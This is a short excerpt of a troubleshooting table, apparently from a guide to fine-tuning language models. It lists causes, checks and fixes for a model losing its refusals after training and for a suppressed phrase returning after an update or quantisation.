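| Lost refusals | A one-sided loss, mislabelled pairs or too few correct refusals in replay | Have a person judge replies to requests the model should decline, topic by topic | Supply reworded refusals as chosen responses and replay refusals on every topic that needs them |
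| The phrase returns after an update | Later data contains it, or quantisation erased small changes | Test full precision and quantised versions, with and without the new data | Remove the phrase from the new data, or repeat the suppression and test at the precision customers will use |
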